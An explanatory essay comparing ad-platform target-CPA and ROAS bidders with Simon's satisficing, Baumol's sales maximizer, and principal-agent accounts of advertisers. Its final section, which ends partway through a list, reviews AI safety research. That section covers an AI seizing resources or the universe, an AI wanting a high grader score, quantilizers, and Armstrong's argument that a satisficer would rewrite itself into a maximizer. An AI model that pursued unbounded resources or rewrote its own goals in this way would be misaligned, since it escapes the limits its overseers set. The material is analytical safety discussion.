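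The reply assumes that the bidder can turn a saving into more conversions, which isn't always possible. Suppose the target is $13, the budget is ample, and the bidder has already bought all 500 available conversions at an average of $12. Getting the same 500 for $10 each wouldn't raise its objective, so here the bidder does satisfice on cost. But it does so because there is nothing left to buy, and lower costs become useful again as soon as a new $25 conversion comes on sale.

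When the budget binds, whether the bidder is a satisficer depends on whether the target is a cap, a set point or a level that is good enough. If it is a cap, the satisficing argument fails at its first step, because the bidder doesn't accept $10 per conversion when it can pay less. It gets the most conversions from a $2,000 budget by paying as little as possible for each, so it chooses a set of purchases that averages $7.50 over any that averages $10. A satisficer might have stopped at the first set it found below $10. The campaigns that beat their targets before August are therefore evidence against calling the old bidder a satisficer on cost.

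If the target is a set point, volume cannot justify the higher cost per conversion, because the bidder spends $2,000 on 200 conversions when the same money would buy 267. Paying more may make results more predictable, which helps an advertiser who plans to raise the budget. But this bidder counts only conversions, and predictability does not add any.

Even so, "satisficer" is the wrong name for Google's new bidder. A satisficer accepts anything at or above its level. Simon's house seller wanted $15,000 and was happy to take $16,200. Slote's moderate person skips an afternoon snack because lunch was enough, but he doesn't give up any of what he already has. A bidder that satisficed on cost at $10 would leave a campaign alone if it was already paying $5. Google's bidder moves the cost up towards $10, so it treats doing better than the target as an error to correct.

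The version of goal programming that counts overshooting as a deviation is a closer match. A thermostat similarly turns on the cooling when a room is warmer than the set temperature.

Formally, a bidder like this can still be a maximizer. It may be maximizing conversions under two constraints, an average cost of exactly $10 and a spending limit of $2,000, which together allow at most 200 conversions. But these constraints make it turn down conversions that a maximizer would normally take. If it has already bought 200 and is offered another for free, accepting would give it 201 for $2,000, an average of about $9.95. A strict set-point bidder has to refuse because it has no money left to bring the average back up, while a cap bidder would accept.

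The bidder might instead maximize nothing except spending, adjusting its bids to keep the average cost per conversion at $10 until the budget is gone. In a budget-limited campaign, both descriptions predict the same 200 conversions, so the results can't show which is true. With an ample budget, a bidder that aimed only for the $10 average could meet it exactly with 40 conversions, ten at each of the four lowest prices, and stop there, while one that also aimed for more conversions would go on to 400.

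Google says that campaigns with ample budgets scale in line with their targets, and Marvin says that the system finds as many conversions as possible at the target, whether or not the budget limits the campaign. If they are right, the bidder still maximizes conversions. But in a budget-limited campaign with a strict set point, the advertiser has already fixed the number of conversions by choosing a budget and a target.

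## Whether approximate bidding is satisficing

So far, the bidder in the example market has had every price in advance. A real bidder can only forecast which auctions are coming and how likely a click is to convert, so it can't work out the best set of purchases. It relies on those forecasts and on a rule that usually gives workable bids. That sounds like satisficing, even if the rule's designers say they are maximizing conversions.

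Simon himself sometimes counted approximate optimization as satisficing. In his Nobel lecture of December 1978, he described two ways to satisfice when a decision is too complicated to solve exactly. One is to work out the best decision for a simplified version of the world, and the other is to keep the picture realistic and settle for a decision that is good enough. He thought neither approach was better in general.

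His example is a company with unpredictable orders. It can keep production steady by holding stock, but stock costs money, and the best balance is very hard to calculate. Simon and three colleagues therefore assumed that all the company's costs followed quadratic curves. The optimal rule under that assumption is easy to compute and needs only the expected sales, not the whole range of possible sales, but it is at best satisfactory for the real company.

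A target-CPA bidder fits this description well. Its bidding formula is optimal if the forecasts are right, the auction is truthful and the bidder knows its multipliers, but in practice none of these conditions holds exactly. Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* gives a looser reading of Simon, that people who satisfice "do as well as they think is possible", which would cover almost any bidder. The researchers who build bidders describe their work as optimization, so the comparison with Simon is an inference from his definitions.

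### Learning the multiplier

Feng, Padmanabhan and Wang (2022), in *Online Bidding Algorithms for Return-on-Spend Constrained Advertisers*, give an algorithm that adjusts the bid as the auctions arrive, so the bidder doesn't need to know the prices in advance. With T as the target CPA and q as the conversion probability, its bid is:

bid = T × (1 + 1/λ) × q

This is the earlier formula, with λ equal to a × T. When a is 1/8, λ is 1.25 and the bid is again $18 times the conversion probability. The algorithm finds λ as follows:

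1. Start with λ = 1, which makes the first bid twice the target times the conversion probability.
2. After each auction, add the slack it produced to a running total. A win adds T × q minus the price, and a loss adds nothing.
3. Set λ to e<sup>−S/√N</sup>, where S is the total slack so far and N is the number of auctions. Money is in units large enough that no single auction is worth or costs more than 1.
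4. Use the new λ for the next bid.

Suppose the 500 conversions in the example market come up one at a time in random order, and the unit is $20. With no slack, the bidder bids $20 per expected conversion. With $200 of slack, it bids $25.64, and if it has overspent by $200, it bids $16.39. As it overspends more, its bid falls toward $10 but never below it.

A budget adds a second multiplier, which rises when the bidder spends faster than an even pace and falls, though never below zero, when the bidder spends more slowly.

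### Regret

Theorists use regret to measure how much an algorithm loses by not knowing the future. Regret is the number of conversions that the best plan chosen with hindsight would have won within the constraints, minus the number the algorithm won. Theorists usually average it over the ways the auctions could turn out. If the best plan wins 400 conversions and the algorithm wins 385, its regret is 15.

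A bidder can have low regret and still overspend its target. One that bought all 500 conversions for $6,000 would have a regret of −100, but it would have spent $1,000 more than its target allows. Feng and colleagues therefore guarantee both that regret grows no faster than the square root of N and that the bidder overspends its target by at most 2√N × log N.

| Number of auctions | Most the bidder can overspend, in units | Overspend per auction, in units |
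|---|---|---|
| 500 | 278 | 0.56 |
| 1 million | 27,600 | 0.028 |
| 100 million | 368,000 | 0.0037 |

For the 500 auctions in the example market, the limit is about $5,560, more than the best plan's total spending. The guarantee is useful only for campaigns that enter a very large number of auctions.

A second version never breaks the target. It begins by bidding the target times the conversion probability, so it can only gain slack. Once it has built up enough slack to cover the worst possible overspend, it switches to the first algorithm. The cautious start loses some conversions, and the limit on regret rises to the order of √N × log N. Feng and colleagues prove the same result for a version that also keeps within a budget. They suggest that a practical bidder could build up slack only when it is about to overspend, which would probably work better, but they have no regret guarantee for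 it.

These proofs assume a simplified world of the kind Simon described, in which auctions are truthful and all come from the same distribution, and the bidder knows the value of each one before it bids.

Even so, the algorithm's shortfall per auction shrinks towards zero as the number of auctions grows. A bidder that stopped at 90% of the possible conversions would fall short by a tenth however many auctions it entered. One that stopped at 400 conversions would reach the maximum in the example market, but would fall 400 short if the market doubled in size.

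### Uncertain conversion rates

Han, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification*, keep this algorithm but no longer assume that the bidder knows the conversion rates. They use the errors in past forecasts to calculate a margin that, when added to each new forecast, should put it at or above the true rate in nearly every auction. The bidder then bids as if the adjusted forecast were the true rate. The margin can be negative if past forecasts were too high.

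Han and colleagues' guarantee depends on the ratio of the largest error in the adjusted forecasts to the smallest true value of any auction. If this ratio is 0.25, then with high probability the bidder gets at least 80% of the conversions the best plan would get, and its average cost is at most 25% above the target. At a ratio of 0.1, the figures are 91% and 10%. These figures leave out terms that matter less as the number of auctions grows. They also show that a more accurate prediction model lowers the upper bound on the largest error.

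The guarantee is weak because a single bad forecast can lower it. If one click has a true conversion rate of 1% and an adjusted forecast of 2%, the ratio is at least 1, and the guarantee covers at most half the best result. A typical campaign should do much better than that.

### Targets that cost points when missed

A bidder can't be certain of meeting its target because its forecasts can be wrong. A budget is easier to enforce, since the platform can stop bidding when the money runs out. Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative Auto-Bidding with Value-Guided Explorations* that nobody can calculate the true CPA until the bidding is over. They and many other researchers therefore treat the target as a soft constraint, so a plan that misses it is penalized but still allowed.

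Su, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *AuctionNet*, use a soft constraint in their benchmark, a simulated ad market based on data from Alibaba, in which 48 bidders compete. The simulator ignores any bid that would exceed a bidder's budget, but it allows bidders to miss their target CPA. Each bidder's score is:

score = conversions × min{(target ÷ actual CPA)<sup>β</sup>, 1}

Su and colleagues say that the exponent β is typically 3, but *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* (2026) gives it as 2 in the official score, and Gao and colleagues also use 2. JD.com's training reward has the same form.

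Suppose the bidder in the example market mistakenly buys 20 of the $20 conversions on top of the best 400. It pays $4,400 for 420 conversions, an average of $10.48. If β is 2, the penalty multiplies its conversions by about 0.911, for a score of 383, compared with 400 if it had bought only the best 400. If β is 3, the score is 365. A hard constraint would disqualify this plan, but under the soft one it still scores higher than buying 300 conversions at an average of $8.

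As with JD.com's reward, a mild penalty can make it worth missing the target on purpose. Suppose the target is $10 per conversion, and a bidder has 100 conversions at exactly that average and can buy ten more at $14 each. Its average would rise to $10.36, and its score would go from 100 to 102.4 if β is 2, but fall to 98.8 if β is 3. A bidder that is exactly on target gains from a small extra purchase if the price per conversion is below T × (1 + 1/β), which here is $15 if β is 2 and $13.33 if β is 3.

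Under a soft target, the score rises with every extra conversion bought within the target, so no number of conversions counts as enough, even though a soft target may look like a good-enough attitude to cost. The score also falls gradually as the bidder misses the target by more, unlike Simon's pay-off, which has only two values.

The bidder built by Gao and colleagues has something like an aspiration level. It uses a Decision Transformer, a model that learns from records of past bidding and chooses its next bids partly from a number representing the score still to be earned. Given a low number, a model of this kind would tend to imitate past bidding that earned a low score. But *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* tests such a model with the number set to the best value achievable within the constraints, which leaves no better result for the bidder to forgo.

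### Paying to explore

A bidder's prediction error can also persist because the error keeps it from winning the clicks that would correct it. Suppose the bidder with the $10 target meets a new search query and predicts that 1% of clicks will convert, when the true rate is 4%. It bids 18 cents a click and loses every time to a rival bidding 50 cents, so it gets no conversion data from the query. At the true rate, these conversions would have cost about $12.50 each, below its $18 limit. Because it keeps passing them up, it looks from outside like a satisficer that has stopped searching.

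Google's *About Smart Bidding Exploration* describes an opt-in feature that bids on more of the searches a campaign is already eligible for. The advertiser sets a ROAS tolerance of 5% to 30%, and the bidder lowers its target by that percentage. In Google's example, a 200% target with a 10% tolerance becomes an effective target of 180%. *Target ROAS tolerance* (Rijo, 2026) cites Google guidance that the actual return should be within about 15% of the effective target, so even a return of 153% would be in the expected range.

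According to Rijo, the ordinary bidder bids only where it already expects to meet the target, so it rarely tries queries with no history of conversions. Google's announcement, *Expand your universe of conversions with Smart Bidding Exploration* (2025), gives the example of a mortgage lender that already bids successfully on "home loan" and, with exploration, can bid more often on searches such as "how to buy a home".

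If every conversion in the example market is worth $40, a 10% tolerance lowers a 400% target to 360% and allows an average cost of $11.11. The bidder can then buy 450 conversions for $5,000 instead of 400 for $4,000. An advertiser could get the same result by lowering the target to 360%, but Google says this generally raises bids across all searches, whereas exploration raises them on particular segments. Exploration also turns off if the budget becomes a constraint.

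Google reports that campaigns using exploration get 19% more conversions on average, and conversions from 18% more search categories. Google also reports in *New AI-powered bidding and budgeting innovations in Search and Shopping* that Search campaigns get 27% more unique converting users. Google's figures don't show how many of the extra conversions a lower target would have brought without exploration. In June 2026, Google extended the feature to Performance Max campaigns without a product feed.

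Simon's house seller lowers his price when no offer meets it, whereas an advertiser using exploration lowers the required return to get more conversions, even though the campaign may already be meeting it. A satisficer who had already met his aspiration level would have no reason to accept a lower return to keep searching.

### Error or contentment

An approximate maximizer and a satisficer can both get fewer conversions than the best plan would. One way to tell them apart is to improve their forecasts while changing nothing else. The maximizer will use the new information to buy more conversions, while a satisficer that has already reached its aspiration level will not.

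Suppose the $16 and $20 conversions in the example market both come from clicks that cost 80 cents. The first kind of click converts 5% of the time and the second 4%, but the bidder can't tell them apart and forecasts about 4.4% for both. After buying the 300 cheapest conversions, it has $600 of slack. It then buys a random mixture of the other clicks at an average of $18 per conversion, which gets it 75 more conversions, for a total of 375. With a better model that separates the two kinds of click, the bidder would use the slack only on the first kind and get 400 in total. An agent with an aspiration level of 350 conversions would stop at 350 with either model, though it might pay less with the better one.

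Han and colleagues came close to this test when they ran the same algorithm on an e-commerce platform's auction records with different forecasts. They scored it by the AuctionNet rule with an exponent of 2. Relative to its score using conversion rates estimated afterwards, the algorithm earned about 94% with the model's raw forecasts and about 98% with the adjusted ones. Better forecasts therefore improved its results, though some of the gain may have come from a smaller penalty for missing the target rather than from more conversions, since the score combines both.

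The test has to allow for three complications. If the old forecasts were too optimistic, the bidder may have been overspending, and better forecasts will make it buy less. If the target is a set point and the budget runs out first, better forecasts can't raise the number of conversions. And a satisficer whose aspiration level rises with success, as Simon thought people's do, might also buy more once buying became easier. We would then have to check whether the design includes a level that the agent compares its results with. The algorithm of Feng and colleagues has no such level for conversions, and it raises its bids whenever it has slack.

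Approximation therefore makes the bidder a satisficer in the Nobel lecture's sense, since the bidder finds an optimum for a simplified world. Approximation does not make it one if satisficing means stopping at the first acceptable option or being indifferent to anything better. The Nobel lecture's sense is also very broad, and includes a Maximize conversions bidder and a chess program that looks for the best move but can examine only some lines of play.

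Simon said in the same lecture that he was concerned with theories of how to decide rather than what to decide. On that reading, "satisficer" describes how the bidder chooses its bids and "constrained maximizer" describes what the bids are meant to achieve, so the same bidder can be both.

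## What the advertiser wants from a target

A shop owner who sets a $10 target CPA may have different aims from the bidder that uses it. Economists call the owner the principal and the bidder, which acts on the owner's behalf, the agent. The bidder counts conversions because its designers built it to, but the owner may care more about profit, or may only want a return that looks reasonable. So even if the bidder maximizes conversions, we can't conclude that the owner maximizes anything.

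### Volume or profit

A value maximizer wants as many conversions, or as much conversion value, as its limits allow. A profit maximizer wants to maximize the total value of its purchases minus their total cost. Badanidiyuru defines both a target-CPA bidder, which is a value maximizer, and a "MAX-CPA" bidder, which is a profit maximizer with a dollar value for each conversion. The MAX-CPA bidder gains only from conversions that cost less than that value, so its limit applies to every purchase and not just to the average.

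Suppose each conversion in the example market is a $40 sale. After paying for the goods, the shop keeps $14, so a conversion is worth $14 to the owner.

| Conversions | Worth at $14 each | Ad cost | Average cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,400 | $400 | $4 | $1,000 |
| 200 | $2,800 | $1,200 | $6 | $1,600 |
| 300 | $4,200 | $2,400 | $8 | $1,800 |
| 400 | $5,600 | $4,000 | $10 | $1,600 |
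| 500 | $7,000 | $6,000 | $12 | $1,000 |

The shop's profit peaks at $1,800 with 300 conversions. With a $10 target, the bidder buys 400 conversions and profit falls to $1,600. The last hundred cost $16 each and lose $2 per sale, but an owner who looks only at the average cost won't notice, because a $10 average seems to leave a $4 profit on every sale.

The owner could earn the $1,800 with either kind of bidder. A MAX-CPA bidder would need the figure $14, which the owner can get from the shop's accounts. A target-CPA bidder would need a target of $8, which the owner can't work out without knowing the prices in the market. If another 100 conversions came on sale at $4, the best target would fall to $7, while the right figure for the MAX-CPA bidder would still be $14. If the owner mistakenly entered $14 as the target, the bidder would buy all 500 conversions and profit would fall to $1,000.

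Advertisers have reasons to use targets anyway. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that a profit maximizer needs values in money, which advertisers can find hard to state. A shop knows its margin on a pair of boots but may not know what a newsletter sign-up is worth. According to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, bidding agents often optimize return on investment instead of profit because of principal-agent problems. For example, an agency whose client judges it by the average return has little reason to check whether the last hundred sales were profitable.

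Specialists don't always distinguish maximizing revenue from maximizing profit. *AiAds* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which describes the advertising system of the Chinese search company Baidu, first says that advertisers who want immediate sales maximize revenue subject to a minimum return on investment, then gives the same advertisers' goal as profit subject to that minimum. It does explain why nobody should maximize the return itself. In the example market, a shop gets the highest return by buying only $4 conversions, and the return is the same for one conversion as for a hundred, so a shop could maximize it by buying just one and making a profit of $10.

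The confusion does no harm when the required return is high enough. In their paper on incentives in auto-bidding, Li and colleagues give the best bid per expected conversion for a profit maximizer with a target CPA as a weighted average of the target and the value of a conversion. With a $7 target, the shop would bid $12 and buy 240 conversions. A value maximizer with the same target would also buy 240, because the target stops both before they reach any conversion that costs more than $14. With a $10 target, the profit maximizer stops at 300 conversions and the value maximizer buys more.

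*Mechanism Design for Value Maximizers* (2016) makes a similar point about a single auction with several ad positions, and tests it on data from Yahoo's ad market. Suppose the upper position brings twice as many clicks as the lower one, and an advertiser refuses to pay more than half of what a click is worth. Each click in the upper position then yields a profit of at least half its value, so two of them yield at least as much as one free click in the lower position. Even an advertiser who cares only about profit will therefore take the position with more clicks. But the argument requires a limit on the cost of each click, and a target CPA limits only the average cost.

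### What happened when reserve prices rose

*Auction Design for ROI-Constrained Buyers* (Golrezaei, Lobel and Paes Leme, 2018) presents evidence that real advertisers have a minimum return. The data come from a field experiment on AdX, Google's advertising exchange, that randomized reserve prices, the lowest prices at which a seller will sell. If the reserve is higher than the runner-up's bid, the winner pays the reserve.

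A profit maximizer with no other limits should bid what an impression is worth to it, whatever the reserve price. But "Auction Design for ROI-Constrained Buyers" found that "a significant set of buyers" lowered their bids when reserve prices rose, and showed that a required minimum return on investment would explain this.

Suppose the shop wants to maximize profit but won't accept an average cost above $8. It bids $14 per expected conversion and buys 300. The exchange then sets a reserve equivalent to $6 per conversion, so the $4 conversions now cost $6. This cuts the slack under the $8 limit from $400 to $200, which is enough for only 50 of the $12 conversions. The shop therefore lowers its highest bid to $12, even though the reserve raised the price only of conversions it still buys. Without the $8 limit, it would have kept bidding $14 and earned $200 less than before the reserve.

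A value maximizer would react in the same way. With a $10 target, the same reserve cuts the two cheapest groups' slack from $800 to $600, so the bidder has to lower its highest bid from $18 to $16. A satisficer that lowered its bids until its return was acceptable again would also react this way, and in this market, so would a bidder with a tight budget. The experiment is good evidence that something limits these buyers, and a minimum return is a natural candidate, but it can't show what, if anything, they maximize within that limit.

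The finding also matters to sellers because a high reserve can lead buyers to bid less everywhere. Golrezaei and colleagues show that when buyers are alike, the best auction is a second-price auction with either a lower reserve or a subsidy.

Other advertisers seem to care about volume. *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* uses a field experiment at a major publisher and finds evidence that advertisers need a minimum number of impressions. An earlier version of the paper, *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets*, reports that with no reserve price, about 19% of advertisers bid roughly 20% more to reach their minimum. As reserve prices rose, the share grew to 32% and the premium to 25%.

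A volume requirement can push bids up because a reserve may put some impressions out of reach, and the advertiser then has to win others. If the shop had to get 300 conversions and the reserve on the $4 group rose to $18, it would have to replace that group's conversions by bidding more to win the $16 group. The two experiments are therefore compatible, and suggest that advertisers differ in which limit matters most to them.

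### Baumol's sales maximizer

In the late 1950s, the economist William Baumol proposed a model of the firm with much the same structure as a target-ROAS bidder. Chirat (2020), in *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)*, traces how he arrived at it. In January 1958 Baumol sent the economist John Kenneth Galbraith a draft in which large firms maximized their sales. Galbraith objected that the draft contradicted itself, because it made sales the managers' main interest but had profits decide what they invested in. Baumol conceded that sales and profits couldn't both take priority. He settled on "a constrained maximization", in which the firm maximizes the value of its sales while keeping profit at or above a minimum acceptable level. He published the theory later that year.

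Baumol gave two main reasons why firms put sales first. A firm whose sales are falling loses market power and puts off customers, retailers and investors. And the managers of a large firm usually don't own it, so they benefit more from its size than from its profit, because size affects their pay and the range of activities they control. In *Sales-Revenue Maximisation*, Curwen (1976) adds power and standing as motives.

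Baumol used "sales" to mean revenue in dollars, so target ROAS is the closest parallel. In the example market, a bidder with a 400% target and a Baumol firm that required a profit of $1,600 would both buy 400 conversions.

The match depends on the size of the market, because Baumol's minimum is an amount of money and a target ROAS is a ratio:

| Conversions on sale at each price | Baumol firm, at least $1,600 profit | Bidder with a 400% target |
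|---|---|---|
| 50 | Can't reach its minimum | 200, for a profit of $800 |
| 100 | 400, for a profit of $1,600 | 400, for a profit of $1,600 |
| 200 | 1,000, for a profit of $2,000 | 800, for a profit of $3,200 |

In the largest market, Baumol's firm can buy everything available and still earn its minimum profit. The target-ROAS bidder stops at 800 because it has to keep the same ratio of revenue to ad spend no matter how much it sells.

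Baumol's firm and the bidder also react differently to overheads. If the shop's rent rises by $200, a profit maximizer stays at 300 conversions, since the rent doesn't change which purchases are profitable. Baumol's firm now needs a profit of $1,800 before the extra rent, so it cuts back from 400 conversions to 300. Baumol similarly argued that a firm can recover higher overheads by raising prices only if it was not already maximizing profit. The rent isn't one of the bidder's inputs, so the bidder keeps buying 400. If the owner responds by tightening the target to 500%, or $8 per sale, the owner and the bidder together behave like Baumol's firm.

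Baumol's firm has a minimum acceptable profit and maximizes sales, so whether it satisfices on profit depends on which part of the theory one looks at. The study site tutor2u describes satisficing as the owners setting minimum acceptable levels of revenue and profit, and lists sales maximization as a separate alternative. Chirat groups Baumol with the theorists of rational maximizing. Baumol questioned only whether firms maximize profit, while Simon and other behavioural theorists questioned whether firms choose rationally.

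Baumol's firm satisfices on profit only in the loose sense of respecting a limit. It knowingly gives up $200 of profit and is content with $1,600. But a satisficer on profit could stop at 200, 300 or 400 conversions, since all three volumes earn at least $1,600, and Baumol's firm always goes on to 400. It also has a use for more profit, since a $600 windfall would let it buy the last hundred conversions, which lose $6 each, and still report $1,600. In Baumol's second version of the theory, from 1962, profit is explicitly a means of making sales grow faster.

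The limit need not be a sign of contentment either. Galbraith, who drew on Baumol's work for his own theory of the corporation, thought that low earnings or losses exposed managers to outside interference, so on his view they want enough profit to prevent it.

### Where targets come from

Perhaps the advertiser is the satisficer. An owner who knows that a conversion is worth $14 and thinks $4 is a decent margin will enter a target CPA of $10 without working out whether another target would earn more. This looks like an aspiration level. Simon's defence of aspiration levels also applies, because finding the best target requires market prices that the owner doesn't know.

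*A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* recommends target CPA to advertisers who have a clear, data-based idea of their ideal CPA. Many advertisers evidently don't have one. In *Google's August 17 Bidding Change*, Bharadwaj (2026) distinguishes targets that advertisers have left loose on purpose from old ones that nobody has revisited, and he also describes some that an account manager inherited and never checked against margins. He writes for Optmyzr, which sells software for adjusting targets. Because he relies on advertisers' comments rather than a survey, his examples show that these practices exist but not how common they are.

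A forgotten target fits Simon's stopping rule fairly well. As long as the campaign beats the target, the owner has no reason to look for anything better. A deliberately loose target is different. Joey Bidner said that some of his best accounts intentionally ran with a low target ROAS or a high target CPA, to give the bidder room to explore and find new customers. He set undemanding targets because he wanted to do more than meet them.

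Another advertiser, Chris Ridley, had a client who wanted a CPA between $30 and $50. The campaign was averaging $35 with the target left at $50 as an upper limit, and Ridley asked Google whether the August 2026 change would push the average towards $50. The answer wouldn't have mattered if the client had been equally happy with any CPA in that range. Google's Ginny Marvin recommended changing the target to $35 to keep the average there.

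That advice makes targets more like the aspirations Simon described, which rise when good results are easy to get. Google's adjustment tool recommends a target based on the campaign's recent performance. Optmyzr's rule tightens a target gradually, and only after the campaign has beaten it over the last 7, 30 and 90 days. Neither is based on what a conversion is worth, so an owner who accepts the recommendation has a more demanding target but may be no nearer to the most profitable one. Rob Johnston, a marketing consultant, similarly complained that a CPA that is efficient at today's volume won't necessarily be efficient tomorrow.

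Owners can keep the same $10 target for different reasons. Google offers a bid simulator that forecasts the effect of changing the target. Suppose it forecasts that an $8 target would earn the owner in the example market $200 more. An owner who never opens the simulator may be satisficing by not looking. One who sees the forecast and keeps the $10 target because $1,600 is enough is satisficing in Slote's stronger sense, knowingly taking less than the best. But an owner might also keep it because a hundred extra customers are worth a loss of $2 each, perhaps because some of them will come back. That owner is maximizing something broader than this month's profit.

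### When it pays to enter a false target

Theorists usually assume that the advertiser has a true target and ask whether entering it is the best policy. Li and colleagues give a two-auction example in which it isn't. The advertiser can win both auctions and stay within its target, but only by bidding above the target. If the platform treats the target as the bid, the advertiser has to overstate its target to win both. Doing so also raises its profit if the value of a conversion exceeds the cost of the more expensive auction. Overstating the target helps because the platform would otherwise leave slack unused, which is close to Bidner's reason for setting loose targets.

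They then prove when honesty is always the best policy and taking part never makes the advertiser worse off. Both hold exactly when the platform meets two conditions:

1. The average cost that it delivers equals the target that the advertiser entered.
2. The advertiser's total gain never falls as the target rises. For a value maximizer the gain is the value of its conversions, and for a profit maximizer it is profit.

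With an ample budget, the bidder in the example market meets the first condition at targets of $8 and $10. A value maximizer gets more conversions at $10, so it has no reason to understate its target. A profit maximizer earns $1,800 at $8 and $1,600 at $10, so it should enter $8 even if the highest average cost per conversion it would tolerate is $10. Li and colleagues prove that if a platform doesn't know what a conversion is worth to a profit maximizer, only trivial designs can elicit honest targets.

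The model has no budget constraint. If the budget binds and the bidder must hit the target exactly, volume falls as the target rises, so even a value maximizer should understate its target.

Rivals complicate the choice of target because they adjust their bids too. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) proves that in second-price auctions an advertiser can sometimes do better by misreporting a budget or a target CPA. Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, find that an advertiser who tightens its target can end up with more revenue. In a second-price auction the loser's bid sets the winner's price, so when one advertiser bids less, a second may pay less. The second may spend the saving on outbidding a third elsewhere, and the third may then have to give up auctions that the first wants.

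Liaw and Zhu find, more reassuringly, that an advertiser never gains by understating its target CPA in a second-price auction. Their result relies on a different definition of honesty. Several outcomes may be stable once all the bidders have adjusted, and the 2023 definition is very strict because it compares the worst outcome of telling the truth with the best outcome of lying. Liaw and Zhu compare worst with worst, or best with best. They leave out overstating, since it could break the advertiser's true limit. They also assume that the advertiser wants volume, so their result doesn't apply to a profit maximizer who enters $8.

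### A contented owner with a maximizing bidder

A satisficing advertiser can use a maximizing bidder, because the advertiser chooses the target and the bidder chooses the bids. The advertiser may pick a target, perhaps by asking only whether the margin is good enough, and leave it unchanged for a year. The bidder then gets as many conversions as that target allows, every day. An advertiser could also search hard for the most profitable target and give it to a bidder that stops at the first acceptable set of bids.

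The bidder keeps buying as many conversions as its target allows, even when the owner is already satisfied. Suppose the owner is happy with a $4 margin and a profit of $1,600, and another 100 conversions become available at $4 each. The bidder then buys 560 in all, as we saw, and profit rises to $2,240. With a $7 target, the shop would have bought 400 and earned $2,800. The $10 target used to cost the owner $200 in lost profit and now costs $560. But because profit has gone up, a satisfied owner has even less reason to check the target.

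## Whether these bidders have bounded ambition

When a contented shop owner uses a maximizing bidder, the mismatch costs the owner some profit. AI safety researchers worry about a similar mismatch in much more capable systems, and some have looked for ways to design agents with bounded ambition. Such an agent can fully achieve its goal, after which it gains nothing from further resources. These researchers don't discuss ad bidders, so what follows applies their definitions to bidders.

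### Why researchers look for such agents

A maximizer pursues only what its designers wrote into its goal. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market and whose goal does not rule out causing a crash. MIRI expects an agent that looks for good plans rather than the best possible one to come up with fewer extraordinary plans, which would make it less useful and less dangerous.

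An agent with an open-ended goal can also nearly always use more money or computing power. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an AI whose utility, the score it gives to outcomes, rises in proportion to its resources. If it has an even chance of seizing the whole universe, people would have to offer it more than half to make it cooperate, because it values the attempt as highly as owning half for certain. Forethought therefore suggests training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before.

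Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares some AI wants to hunger. Almost anyone would steal if that were the only way to eat, but food is fairly cheap, so a society can remove the motive by making sure people have enough. Developers could just as easily satisfy an AI that only wanted a high score from a grader by giving it the score. Redwood Research warns that an AI that wants a high score might also have more ambitious wants, and that satisfying the easily satisfied ones could leave it free to pursue those.

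### Three designs

Suppose we want a bidder's objective to count only the first 400 conversions. Let n be the number of conversions the bidder gets, and let E denote the expected value, or average over the possible results.

A *threshold satisficer* has met its goal once its expected score reaches a set level. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes one with a threshold of nine paperclips. It meets its goal once it is 90% sure of having made ten, since 90% of ten is nine. For the bidder, the test is whether E[n] is at least 400.

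A *bounded-utility maximizer* maximizes the expected value of a utility that stops increasing at a ceiling. With a ceiling of 400, the bidder would maximize E[min(n, 400)].

The two designs treat risk differently. A gamble with a 1% chance of 40,000 conversions and a 99% chance of none has an expected value of 400 conversions, which is enough for the threshold satisficer. The bounded-utility maximizer counts the 40,000 as only 400, so it values the gamble at four conversions.

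A bounded-utility maximizer can have reason to keep buying clicks after a threshold satisficer has enough. Suppose each click has a 5% chance of converting, and conversions appear only days later. A bidder that buys 8,000 clicks can expect 400 conversions, which is enough for the threshold satisficer. But about half the time it will get fewer, and the shortfall averaged over all possible results is about eight conversions. The bounded-utility maximizer can reduce that average to about 0.2 by buying 8,800 clicks, and the next click would still help a little. Armstrong's bounded paperclip maker similarly keeps counting the paperclips it has already made. Strictly speaking, then, a bounded-utility maximizer has bounded ambition only if it can be certain of reaching its ceiling.

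Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed a third design, the *quantilizer*. It starts with a set of actions, each weighted, for example, by how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction, in proportion to the original weights.

Suppose a human campaign manager is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 bidding plans. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks them by expected conversions and picks one of the best 100 at random. If one plan would do serious harm that expected conversions don't measure, the manager has a 0.1% chance of choosing it. A maximizer is certain to choose it if it ranks first. The quantilizer's chance is at most 1%, ten times the manager's. This tenfold limit applies to every plan, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times the manager's. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the limit is 100 times. According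 to MIRI, Taylor showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep to such a limit.

The limit weakens when the quantilizer chooses repeatedly. If the harm occurs only when the bad plan runs two days in a row, the manager's chance of causing it is one in a million, and the quantilizer's is up to one in ten thousand. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that designers will be tempted to keep narrowing the top fraction because performance seems to improve, even as the risk rises, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that both satisficers and quantilizers will give up too much performance to be worthwhile safety measures. In a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, a co-author of the risk-aversion proposal said that how to train a quantilizer at all is an open problem.

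MIRI describes quantilizing as a formal version of satisficing, but a quantilizer's ambition can still be unlimited. If it ranks plans by conversions, it always ranks a plan that yields 500 above one that yields 400, even though it is cautious about how it gets them.

### Would a satisficer stay a satisficer?

Armstrong argued that an agent able to rewrite itself might not remain a threshold satisficer for long:

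1. An agent that maximizes a goal does at least as well by that goal, on average, as one that satisfices it. The maximizer always makes the best decision, and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. (Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others punish maximizers.)
2. So if a satisficer has a plan that would reach its threshold, it could also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry out the plan.
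3. If the plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting is the easier way.
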